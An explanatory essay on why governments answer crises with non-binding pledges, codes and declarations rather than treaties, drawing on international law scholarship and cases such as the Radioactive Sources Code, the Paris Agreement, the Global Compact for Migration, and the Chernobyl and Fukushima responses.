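# Voluntary pledges and soft law in place of treaties after international crises

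## What soft law is and how it differs from a treaty

Soft law is a legal term for written international commitments that set out how signatories should behave but do not legally bind them. It includes summit declarations, codes of conduct and joint statements by governments and companies. A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. Governments regularly make both kinds of commitment, often under pressure in the months after an accident, an attack or a financial collapse. The choice determines what anyone can do if a signatory later breaks a commitment.

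Non-binding texts have become common enough that the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, put them on its programme in 2023. Some fifty delegations commented the following year. According to the commission's rapporteur in Forteau (2025), *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, most of them thought the work useful because the number of such agreements keeps growing. They also asked the commission to preserve the flexibility of these texts.

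### What makes a text a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the basic rules. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, whatever its title, that is governed by international law. Making one usually takes several steps. Negotiators settle the text and governments sign it. For most important treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the contents, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The government then often submits the treaty to a parliament before ratifying it, which means formally declaring to the other states its consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force once it has met its own conditions, typically a minimum number of ratifications, and it binds only the states that have joined. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998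 but never ratified it, so its emissions target was never binding.

A treaty differs from a pledge in that the states that made it intended to be legally bound. The document's title is a poor guide to that intention. In 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a "memorandum of understanding" between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty. In 2025 it found that the "Bata Convention", on which Gabon relied in a dispute with Equatorial Guinea over land and islands, was not a treaty with legal force. Careful drafters of pledges therefore state in the text that it is not legally binding. Members of the commission disagreed about how much weight that statement deserves. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, argued that it should settle the matter, since there is no reason to doubt an intention that the parties have spelled out. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*,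 reported as chair of the drafting committee that its members had chosen to call such a statement "normally sufficient", because other clauses might contradict it.

Some texts combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, mentions two regional texts on maritime security, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct. Each is expressly non-binding except for a single provision, which covers mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and consultations in the Jeddah Amendment. Such texts are rare, and the International Law Commission (ILC) has not yet decided what to do with them.

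### What follows when a state breaks its word

A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrong under international law. It must stop the breach and make reparation to the states it has injured. Those states may take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a prior wrong. If the breach violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, they may also be able to suspend or end the treaty. Some treaties also provide for a tribunal. At the World Trade Organization, a government that wins a case can obtain permission to withdraw trade concessions of equal value from a loser that does not comply (Shaffer and Pollack 2010, *Hard vs. Soft Law*). Where a parliament has made the treaty part of national law, citizens may be able to sue their government in its own courts.

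A state cannot use any of these routes when its partner breaks a pledge. It can complain in public, stop keeping its own side of the agreement, or retaliate in ways that were already lawful. The state that broke the pledge loses reputation, but probably less than if it had broken a treaty. The law professor Andrew Guzman, whose account Shaffer and Pollack summarise, thinks states choose soft law partly because they are unsure whether they will comply and want the consequences of failure to be small. In *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?*, a 2008 post on the blog Opinio Juris, Guzman also observed that soft law agreements almost never contain procedures for resolving disputes.

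The contrast between treaties and soft law can be overstated. No police force enforces treaties, and many breaches never reach a court. The political scientist Charles Lipson called the phrase "binding agreement", in international affairs, "a misleading hyperbole", though he also held that the more formal and public a promise is, the more a state loses by breaking it. A pledge can also have legal effects. According to Fife, the commission's members expect that courts may use a non-binding agreement to help interpret a treaty, and that it may have binding effects in a country's own legal system.

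### Declarations, codes and calls

Most of the non-binding texts that follow a crisis are political declarations, voluntary codes or multistakeholder calls. A political declaration is a text that governments adopt, usually at a summit or a diplomatic conference. A famous example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two sides of the Cold War set out principles on borders, security and human rights. A voluntary code is a set of rules of conduct that states or companies say they will follow. It tends to be longer and more practical than a declaration because officials or managers have to apply it. A multistakeholder call is a text that governments, companies and civil society groups endorse together.

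Companies cannot write treaties. The international lawyer Dinah Shelton, in remarks summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2000), gave the example of the Sullivan and MacBride principles, codes for firms doing business in apartheid South Africa and in Northern Ireland, which had to be soft law because they involved private actors. The commission's new definition of a non-binding agreement also leaves companies out. It covers states, their ministries, agencies and cities, and international organisations, and its drafters deliberately dropped a phrase that might have included private entities. A call signed by both a president and a chief executive therefore falls outside both the law of treaties and the United Nations' main attempt to clarify the alternatives to treaties.

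### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text binds is only part of what a signatory wants to know about it. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, proposed a way of describing the rest, and most later writing on the subject starts from it. They rate an international arrangement on three dimensions:

- **Obligation:** whether, and how strictly, the text binds the parties legally.
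- **Precision:** how clearly the wording tells the parties what they must do, and so how little room it leaves for convenient readings.
- **Delegation:** how much authority the parties have handed to a third party, such as a court or an expert body, to interpret the rules, watch over them or settle disputes.

Hard law scores high on all three dimensions. Trade law comes closest to this, with its detailed rules and panels of judges. An arrangement that is weaker on any one dimension is soft law. A summit declaration is soft because it does not bind. A fully ratified treaty whose parties promise to "cooperate as appropriate" is also soft, because the promise is so imprecise that almost any conduct would satisfy it. A strict treaty without a tribunal or a monitor is soft as well. As Shaffer and Pollack explain, a government accused of breaking such a treaty can easily offer its own legal justification,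 because nobody has the authority to contradict it.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, Kal Raustiala (2005), also a law professor, objects to the breadth of this definition. He thinks "soft law" conflates legality, substance and structure, which vary independently. Legality is the form of the agreement. Substance is what it requires, and in particular its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Structure is the machinery for monitoring and for dealing with violations. Depth and structure come in degrees, but legality does not: an agreement is either a contract, Raustiala's word for a legally binding accord, or a pledge, which is not binding. He concedes that courts occasionally meet doubtful cases, such as the exchange of notes that the International Court of Justice read as a treaty between Qatar and Bahrain, but regards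 these as oddities.

The best evidence for this view comes from domestic law. An American statute tells the federal government to use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, which is a very vague requirement. Courts are unlikely to enforce many constitutional provisions. Neither is usually called soft law, and Raustiala sees no reason to treat international rules differently.

The term "soft law" can obscure the difference between an agreement's legal form and its content. The Basel Accord of 1988 was a pledge, yet it contained detailed rules for a whole industry on how much capital banks must hold. The committee behind it has said that its conclusions never had legal force and were never meant to. By contrast, the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty in 2002 that codified nuclear arms reductions their presidents had already announced, without changing the promised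 cuts.

Shaffer and Pollack side with Abbott and Snidal but grant half of the objection. They write that a judge looking back at a dispute sees an instrument as either binding or not. Negotiators looking forward have more options, because they can draft a treaty so loosely, or with so little supervision, that it constrains them hardly more than a declaration would. That is a fair account of how governments bargain, but it does not make "soft law" a good name for a loose treaty. Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, report that scholars still disagree about whether the term describes a coherent category at all. Finding out whether pledges turn into treaties requires a distinction between the two that does not depend on the quality of the drafting. The narrower meaning of soft law, a written pledge that does not bind, provides that distinction. The three dimensions can then be used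 to describe how demanding any text is for its signatories, whether or not it is binding.

### A pledge with detailed rules: the Radioactive Sources Code

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat cancer, and engineers use them to look for cracks in pipelines. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried that terrorists might steal a source and scatter its contents with explosives, a "dirty bomb". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear organisation, already had a code of conduct on such sources, which its member states then strengthened. The agency's board approved the revised *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* in September 2003.

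The code is not legally binding. The IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit, recognised this when it welcomed the code, and then created a substitute for ratification. It urged each state to write to the Director General that it supported the agency's efforts and was "working toward following the guidance" in the code. The agency publishes a list of the states that have written. An IAEA circular, *Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources* (2005), repeats the members' resolution that this procedure is exceptional, has "no legal force" and sets no precedent for other codes.

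The International Atomic Energy Agency's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources is not legally binding, but it is precise. It covers sources in Categories 1 to 3, the most dangerous on the agency's five-category scale, from manufacture to disposal. Each state should have a regulator with real powers and keep a national register of at least the sources in the top two categories. Before allowing the export of a source in those two categories, a state should confirm that the importing state has authorised the recipient to have it. The agency added separate guidance on imports and exports in 2004 and on disused sources in 2017. Officials who want to comply can use these texts almost as a checklist.

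The code delegates little authority. The IAEA keeps the list of states, sends out questionnaires and, by its own account, convenes a meeting every three years where countries describe and compare their progress. Attendance is voluntary, and nobody has the power to inspect a state or declare it in default. By December 2005, 77 states had written a letter supporting the code, but only 13 had given notice that they would act on the import and export guidance, and fewer than a dozen had answered the self-assessment questionnaire. The IAEA now counts 153 supporting states, but that figure is based on letters received and doesn't show whether states have secured their radioactive sources.

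### A treaty with voluntary targets: the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change, which governments adopted in December 2015, is a treaty by every test in the Vienna Convention. States ratified it, and it entered into force in November 2016, after at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions had joined.

The Paris Agreement's binding duties are mostly procedural. Under Article 4, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a "nationally determined contribution", a climate plan with a target that the party chooses, and must submit a new one every five years. The earlier Kyoto Protocol had bound industrial countries to numerical emissions targets, but in Paris the parties agreed only to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their own targets. On the last day of the conference, the American delegation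 objected that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide cuts, which would have made those cuts legally binding. The secretariat then read out a list of technical corrections that included changing "shall" to "should".

The duty to try is still a legal duty. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded that the parties must act with due diligence in both setting and pursuing their targets. A government can therefore break the treaty by ignoring a target it has announced, but not by missing one after a serious effort. Delegation is again modest. Expert teams review the parties' reports, and a compliance committee works in what Article 15 calls a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. In this kind of arrangement, which diplomats call pledge and review, each party sets its own promise and the parties then examine one another's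 promises and results.

The non-binding code is in some respects more demanding than the Paris Agreement. It specifies what a government should do with a radioactive cobalt source in considerably more detail than the Paris Agreement specifies how far a government should cut its emissions. But the Paris Agreement is a treaty, so its parties have legal obligations to each other, and a court can rule on what those obligations are.

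### Pledges after crises

Governments facing a disaster can write a strict treaty, a loose one, a detailed pledge or a vague one, and history has examples of each. They have settled for a pledge more often than the scale of the events might suggest. On one reading, the pledge is a first step that sets a standard while attention is high, and the standard later hardens into a treaty, a statute, a contract term or another enforceable rule. On the other reading, the pledge relieves the pressure to act and so displaces a binding rule that might otherwise have followed. The same dispute now surrounds the commitments that governments and AI companies have made at summits since 2023. Settling it requires knowing why governments choose pledges, whether signatories keep them, and what became of the texts that earlier crises produced.

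| Crisis | Resulting text | Year | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Titanic*, 1912 | International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | 1914 | Treaty |
| Failure of the Herstatt bank, 1974 | Basel Concordat | 1975 | Voluntary code |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Treaty |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 1986 | Treaty |
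| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Revised Code of Conduct on Radioactive Sources | 2003 | Voluntary code |
| Fukushima reactor accident, 2011 | Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety | 2015 | Political declaration |
| WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, 2017 | Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace | 2018 | Multistakeholder call |
| Christchurch mosque attacks, 2019 | Christchurch Call | 2019 | Multistakeholder call |

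## Why governments choose a pledge when a crisis demands action

After a disaster, governments have to show within months that they are acting, and usually that they are acting together. That timetable explains much of their preference for pledges. Treaties also have drawbacks even when there is no crisis. Political scientists and lawyers disagree about which of these matter most, so they make different predictions about when governments will settle for a pledge and whether anything firmer will follow.

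### From shock to signed text

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at almost the same moment. Groups that already wanted a change can point to the event as proof that existing policy has failed. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared American hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the amount of damage did not determine how much policy debate followed. Hurricanes led to little debate because hardly anyone had organised to demand new rules, while earthquakes led to more because scientists and engineers had proposals ready. A text that exists before a crisis has an advantage after it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, had a code on radioactive sources before September 2001 and only needed to strengthen it.

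Public attention to a crisis doesn't last. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in a 1972 essay on American environmental policy, which Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs described five stages. In the first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. In the second, a dramatic event alarms people, and they feel "euphoric enthusiasm" about solving the problem quickly. In the third, they discover that a solution would cost a great deal and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem, as drivers benefit from the traffic that causes smog. In the fourth, interest declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention for a long period, with occasional revivals.

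Governments can draft and sign a declaration while the public is still enthusiastic about solving the problem. A treaty takes longer, so its negotiators are likely to reach the clauses about who pays just as the public discovers the costs, and parliaments may vote on it after most people have lost interest. Downs gave one reason to act early, even if the action is modest. Agencies and programmes that governments create while attention is high tend to survive and keep working on the problem afterwards, with less money and publicity. A pledge that sets up a secretariat or a regular meeting might last in the same way.

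Downs wrote about domestic politics in one country and gave examples but no measurements. He also limited the cycle to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting for long. A financial crash that puts millions of people out of work does not fit that description well. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) partly tested the cycle by comparing public concern with the creation and reorganisation of government bodies. Governments were busiest when concern peaked or just afterward. Officials do seem to act while people are watching, so it matters what they can finish in that time.

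A summit gives governments a deadline for responding to a crisis. Leaders call a meeting or already have one scheduled, and their officials need a text they can finish by then. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington and issued a declaration with an action plan, part of which their finance ministers were to carry out by 31 March 2009. The leaders met again in London two days after that date. Governments could not have negotiated and ratified a treaty on financial regulation in the same period.

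Officials drafting by consensus must also satisfy the least willing government in the room. Guzman and Meyer point out that states that want deep cooperation can be held back by states that will accept only shallow cooperation, because each can withhold its consent. A reluctant government may ask for a vaguer verb, an exemption or the removal of a date, and it has more reason to do this to a treaty than to a declaration. Gruchalla-Wesierski (1984), in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"*, observed that treaty negotiations tend to water down the norms on the table, and that a treaty conference may keep away governments that would have accepted the same norms in a non-binding text. Willing states can conclude a treaty without the others, but it binds only those that join, which is little use if the state that stays out is the one whose reactors or banks caused the alarm.

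### Lipson on speed and ratification

*Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives four motives for avoiding treaties. Governments want to avoid a formal and visible national commitment, escape the political obstacles of ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, and keep the freedom to modify or renounce what they have agreed.

Arms control treaties can take years to complete, as the longer version of Lipson's article in the reader *International Law and International Relations* shows. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 more than three. SALT I, the first agreement limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, took more than two years. Its successor, SALT II, took seven, and the Senate never approved it. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty,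 so a president with a narrow majority, or none, has a strong reason to look for another instrument. Lipson thought executives in general prefer agreements they can control without legislative advice or consent.

The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis is Lipson's most striking case. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a conciliatory letter. Kennedy accepted its basic terms the next day and set a short deadline for a reply. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. Kennedy's brother Robert conveyed further points to the Soviet ambassador orally because they were too sensitive to write down. The bargain also included an understanding about American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Lipson argues that the two governments used letters because time was short, and that some promises were oral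 because the United States was concerned about its image and its place in NATO. The most dangerous confrontation of the nuclear age ended without a treaty, so a subject's importance evidently doesn't determine the form of the agreement.

If Lipson is right, pledges should be most common when governments must act within days or weeks, when a government doubts that its legislature will agree, and when conditions are changing fast. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, set their production quotas informally so that they can adjust them to the market. Most arms control agreements were treaties because weapons take years to build and satellites can observe them, so each side could estimate what it would gain or lose over the life of the agreement.

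Governments sign declarations after disasters in order to be seen signing them, so a desire for secrecy does little to explain them. The wish to act quickly and avoid ratification explains more. Once the emergency is over, governments could in principle turn their declaration into a treaty, but Lipson wrote that the parties to informal bargains more often than not have no intention of extending them to longer periods or more formal obligations. That supports the view of pledges as a way to relieve pressure, although he was generalising from a set of well-chosen cases about informal bargains of every kind, including secret ones. Two decades later, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of his ideas.

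### Abbott and Snidal on bargaining, sovereignty and uncertainty

Abbott and Snidal classify agreements by obligation, precision and delegation. They think negotiators may deliberately choose soft law, which has less of each, because it is easier to achieve, takes less away from a state's sovereignty, helps governments cope with uncertainty and makes compromise easier between parties with different interests.

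Negotiating a binding text takes a lot of work because every ministry and its lawyers must consider how a clause might one day apply to them. The work should increase with the number of parties and with how much they disagree over who gains and who loses. Soft law should therefore be most common in large groups of dissimilar states. In international economic law, for example, Gruchalla-Wesierski describes how rich countries supported the aim of giving poorer ones trade preferences without asking for the same in return. They would endorse the principle in non-binding texts but bind themselves to it only in specific agreements, whereas poorer countries wanted it to bind every rich country.

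The sovereignty cost of a rule is the freedom of action a state gives up when it accepts the rule or an outside judge. This cost should be highest where the rule touches defence, policing or border control, so if this explanation is right, governments will insist on pledges in those areas. Uncertainty after a technical failure is another reason to choose a pledge. Investigators may need years to establish what went wrong, and governments hesitate to bind themselves to a remedy before they know the cause. A pledge lets them begin while they learn. If uncertainty is the main obstacle, pledges should develop into binding rules as knowledge improves, but better knowledge won't remove an obstacle rooted in sovereignty. Uncertainty is therefore the most encouraging explanation for anyone who regards a pledge as a first step.

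In *Design of International Agreements*, Andrew Guzman (2003) is not convinced that governments choose pledges for their flexibility. He reasons that a government would like flexibility for itself but wants its partner held to the bargain, and that flexibility for both makes the agreement worth less to both. It would help only if treaties punished violations so severely that states complied even when compliance did more harm than good, and international sanctions are too weak for that. States worried about the future can also write an escape clause into the treaty or allow withdrawal at short notice.

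This objection to Abbott and Snidal's account is strong in ordinary times. It is weaker just after an accident, because an escape clause takes time to draft, which negotiators may not have, and requires them to foresee roughly what they might need to escape from. Guzman accepts the domestic argument for pledges, which is that an executive can conclude one faster than a treaty and without the approval of a legislature whose support is in doubt.

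In their later work Guzman and Meyer give flexibility a more limited role. They think soft law is formally no easier to amend than a treaty, but has the advantage that a state can break a non-binding rule openly, with only modest damage to its reputation, and challenge the others to accept a new one. Their example began with a crisis in 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device. In response, exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines came to rule out civilian nuclear trade with India. By 2005 the United States wanted that trade, and it negotiated a deal with India without first consulting the group. In December 2006 Congress changed American law to permit the deal. Many of the group's members objected, but on 6 September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade.

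Guzman and Meyer expect states to choose soft law for this purpose when circumstances may change, when a formal renegotiation might fail, and when one state or a few can lead the rest to a new rule. The leading states are usually powerful. Koremenos quotes the lawyer Jacob Cogan, who similarly argues that informal agreements allow authority to follow differences in power that states cannot formally acknowledge. A pledge adopted after a crisis may therefore give flexibility mainly to its strongest signatory.

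### Guzman and Meyer on coordination

Some agreements need no enforcement because no party gains by departing from them. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, European governments wanted stricter inspections of foreign ships in their ports. This led to the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control of 1982, a non-binding arrangement under which maritime authorities inspect ships by common procedures. Guzman and Meyer treat it as a coordinating device. Once the authorities have agreed on a procedure, each is better off using the same one as the others.

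When governments would keep either a pledge or a treaty, the two should work equally well, and the choice depends on small conveniences. Mid-level specialists can conclude a pledge, whereas a binding agreement needs slower forms of approval. In the United States, for example, officials need State Department clearance before they can conclude a binding agreement. Guzman and Meyer admit that they have no general theory of which form states will choose in these cases, but their account does help in interpreting the record of compliance. Governments may keep a pledge about common reporting forms or emergency contacts because it requires nothing they would rather not do, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they will treat a pledge that costs them money.

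### Loss avoidance

Guzman and Meyer's "loss avoidance" theory deals with promises that a state may later want to break. It starts from a difference between treaties and ordinary contracts. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages, which transfer money from one party to the other without making the two poorer overall. A state that breaks a treaty seldom pays damages. It loses reputation, so other governments trust its next promise less, but its treaty partner gains nothing comparable. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, its reputation would suffer around the world, and the United States would gain very little from that loss. Retaliation can even hurt both sides, as when a country raises tariffs against a trading partner and its own consumers pay more.

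The parties therefore face a trade-off when they choose between a treaty and a pledge. If they would keep a pledge anyway, a treaty adds nothing. If they would break a pledge but keep a treaty, the treaty helps. If they would break either one, a treaty only makes the breach more damaging. A treaty is the better choice when it is likely to prevent enough violations to make up for the extra damage from those that still happen.

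The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a violation, *H* the harm that a violation does, and *L* the joint loss from the sanctions that follow it. The subscript *s* stands for soft law and *h* for hard law, here a treaty. The parties as a group do better with the treaty when

(*p*ₛ − *p*ₕ) × *H* > *p*ₕ × *L*ₕ − *p*ₛ × *L*ₛ

The left side is the harm the treaty is expected to prevent, and the right side is the additional loss from sanctions the treaty is expected to cause. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

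| | Pledge | Treaty with a small effect | Treaty with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harm from a violation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint loss from sanctions | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected total loss | 44 | 45 | 30 |

A treaty that lowers the chance of a violation from 0.4 to 0.3 prevents an expected harm of 10 but adds 11 in losses from sanctions, so the pledge is slightly better. If the treaty lowers the chance to 0.2, it prevents 20 and adds only 6, so it is clearly better. Guzman's 2003 article contains a similar calculation for a clause that sends disputes to a tribunal. Each of two countries gains 5 if both comply. If both break the agreement, each gains nothing without the clause and loses 2 in reputation with it. Without the clause, they comply half the time and each expects to gain 2.5. With it, each expects to gain 2.2 if compliance rises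 to 60 per cent and 2.9 if it rises to 70 per cent.

On this theory, governments should choose pledges when they doubt that a treaty would change much behaviour. But even the treaty with the small effect becomes the better choice once the harm from a violation exceeds 110. Governments often learn from a disaster that a breach of safety rules can do far more harm than they had thought, so loss avoidance alone should push them towards treaties. If they sign a pledge instead, the more likely reasons are a shortage of time, concern about sovereignty, or a belief that no treaty would restrain the state they are worried about.

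The calculation also concerns the parties' joint interest, but each government negotiates for itself. A government that expects to violate the agreement will give more weight to its own lost reputation than to the harm to its neighbours. Guzman notes that political leaders may also win support at home by punishing a foreign government, which offsets part of the loss and makes treaties more attractive. The theory does not explain why states sign treaties as often as they do, and in the 2008 post on Opinio Juris, Guzman conceded that he had no satisfying explanation for this apparent preference.

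### The Global Compact for Migration

In 2015 more than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe by sea, and over 3,000 people died or disappeared in the Mediterranean. That September, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a two-year-old Syrian boy, lying drowned on a Turkish beach. Governments argued over who should take people in, and several closed their borders. The United Nations called a summit in New York for 19 September 2016.

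Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had hoped that leaders would adopt a compact on sharing responsibility for refugees at the summit, with the aim of resettling a tenth of the world's refugees each year. The negotiators dropped the target and postponed the compact for two years. They also weakened an early draft's statement that detention is never in a migrant child's best interest, changing "never" to "seldom, if ever". All 193 member states then adopted the New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants by consensus, undertaking to negotiate two further texts by 2018, one on refugees and one on migration.

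The United States left the migration talks in December 2017, arguing that the New York Declaration, which the previous administration had supported, was incompatible with American sovereignty. The other governments finished the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration on 13 July 2018, after six rounds of negotiation led by Mexico and Switzerland. The compact has 23 objectives, ranging from identity papers and smuggling to the cost of sending money home. It describes itself as a "non-legally binding, cooperative framework" and reaffirms each state's sovereign right to decide its own migration policy.

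Hungary withdrew from the compact later in July. Austria followed at the end of October, and by early December Australia, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Poland and Slovakia, among others, had said they would stay out. Most had accepted the text in the summer. Slovakia's foreign minister, Miroslav Lajčák, who had presided over the General Assembly during the negotiations, offered his resignation when his country's parliament rejected the compact. Belgium's largest coalition party left the government because the prime minister, Charles Michel, insisted on supporting it. Michel attended the conference in Marrakesh that adopted the compact on 10 December, and he resigned eight days later. Switzerland, which had helped to lead the talks, stayed away from the conference because its parliament wanted to debate the text first.

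The General Assembly endorsed the Global Compact for Migration on 19 December 2018 by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the United States voted against it. The abstainers included Australia, Austria, Italy and Switzerland, and another 24 members did not vote. Brazil voted in favour, withdrew in January 2019 after a change of president, and rejoined in 2023 after another.

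Several of the usual reasons for preferring a pledge did not apply to the migration compact. It came more than three years after the photograph, when arrivals in Europe had fallen to a small fraction of the 2015 figure, and it did not keep parliaments out. Concern about sovereignty explains the quarrel better, since control over who may enter is one of the powers governments guard most closely. The companion compact on refugees, also non-binding, passed the General Assembly by 181 votes to 2. Most states had long since accepted binding duties towards refugees under the 1951 convention, so they had little more to give up by supporting it.

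The opponents also disputed the claim that the migration compact was harmless because it was not binding. Austria's government feared that it might contribute to customary law, the unwritten international law that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. The United States accused the compact's supporters of using soft law to obtain what they could not get in a treaty. The accusation had some merit. A convention on the rights of migrant workers, open for signature since 1990, had taken more than twelve years to enter into force and still had no major Western destination country among its parties. Supporters of the compact could reasonably hope that repeated references to it would influence courts and officials.

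The objections may also have been aimed mainly at domestic audiences. The text did not change between July and November 2018, but voters took more notice of it as parties and campaigners hostile to immigration made it an issue. Rejecting a non-binding text is an easy way for a government to look firm. Both explanations probably apply, to degrees that differ between governments. The compact created no legal obligations, so Brazil could leave and return without owing anyone anything, but Michel lost his governing majority by supporting it.

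## Crises that did produce treaties

Some crises have led to treaties, in one case within five months, and an explanation of why governments prefer pledges has to fit those cases too. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 make the best comparison, because they involved the same industry, the same international agency and many of the same governments, yet only Chernobyl led to new treaties on nuclear safety. An oil spill off Cornwall in 1967 and the COVID-19 pandemic are also useful, because in both cases the new rules would cost somebody a lot of money.

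### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Other governments therefore had the specific complaint that the Soviet Union had not warned them.

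Hardly any binding international rules on nuclear safety existed at the time. Governments had long accepted such rules for aircraft and ships, but a power station stays in one country, and its safety had seemed to be that country's business, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In the 1960s the IAEA had given up on a general treaty on emergency assistance. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania revived the idea, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the agency to convene governments to prepare one. Members saw the benefits of a binding text but expected negotiations to take time, so they first had experts write advisory guidelines that might later serve as the basis for a treaty. The agency issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents with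 cross-border effects in 1985.

The soft law that governments adopted after the 1979 accident did not produce a prompt warning in 1986, but it gave negotiators a starting point. On 21 May 1986 the agency's board decided to convene government experts. Watanabe reports in *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 article in the agency's bulletin, that experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions (a common name for treaties with many parties) within five weeks, by mid-August. A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force a month later, and the convention on emergency assistance did so in February 1987.

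The notification convention requires a state to warn others when an accident on its territory releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger people there. It covers reactors, fuel and waste plants, transport, and medical or industrial sources, whether civilian or military. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires even less. States tell the IAEA what experts and equipment they could offer, but when another state requests help, each decides whether it can provide any and on what terms.

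Neither convention required anyone to change a reactor. Any state might one day need a warning from a neighbour, and a state that gives one risks little more than embarrassment. The notification convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

Governments took much longer to settle the more expensive questions raised by Chernobyl. They revised the treaties on compensation for nuclear damage in negotiations from 1988 to 2004. In 1994, eight years after the accident, they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, on how countries build, run and supervise nuclear power plants. It binds its parties to general principles, while the IAEA's detailed technical standards remain voluntary. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another about them. Norbert Pelzer, a German nuclear lawyer, argued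 in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that states would accept only this mixture of binding and soft law for nuclear safety.

### Fukushima and the Vienna Declaration

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled the surrounding towns. Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and had reported to the other parties in 2010 that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, concludes that Japan had not met the treaty's requirements on the independence of its regulator or the siting of its plants. The other parties had no means of compelling Japan to comply.

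Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and inspections by foreign experts compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011 the agency's members instead endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, a voluntary programme of safety assessments, expert reviews and meetings. By early 2015 nearly all the convention's parties with nuclear plants had reassessed how well those plants could withstand extreme events, or had committed to do so.

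Switzerland wanted a legal obligation as well. In December 2013 it proposed adding two sentences to Article 18 of the convention, which covers design and construction. Countries would have to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The proposal added that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out improvements, according to IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015). At a review meeting in April 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal within a year.

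The dispute was mainly about existing plants. Most European governments had for years required operators to keep upgrading their reactors, at a time when regulated electricity monopolies could absorb the cost. Operators in the United States sold power in competitive markets, and their regulator had relied on cheaper measures that it considered effective. American experts acknowledged that a duty to rebuild older reactors might force many of them to close. The amendment would therefore have cost the United States, its leading opponent, far more than its European supporters. Reactor manufacturers also lobbied their governments, because designs differ in how they contain a molten core and each manufacturer feared that detailed requirements would favour a competitor.

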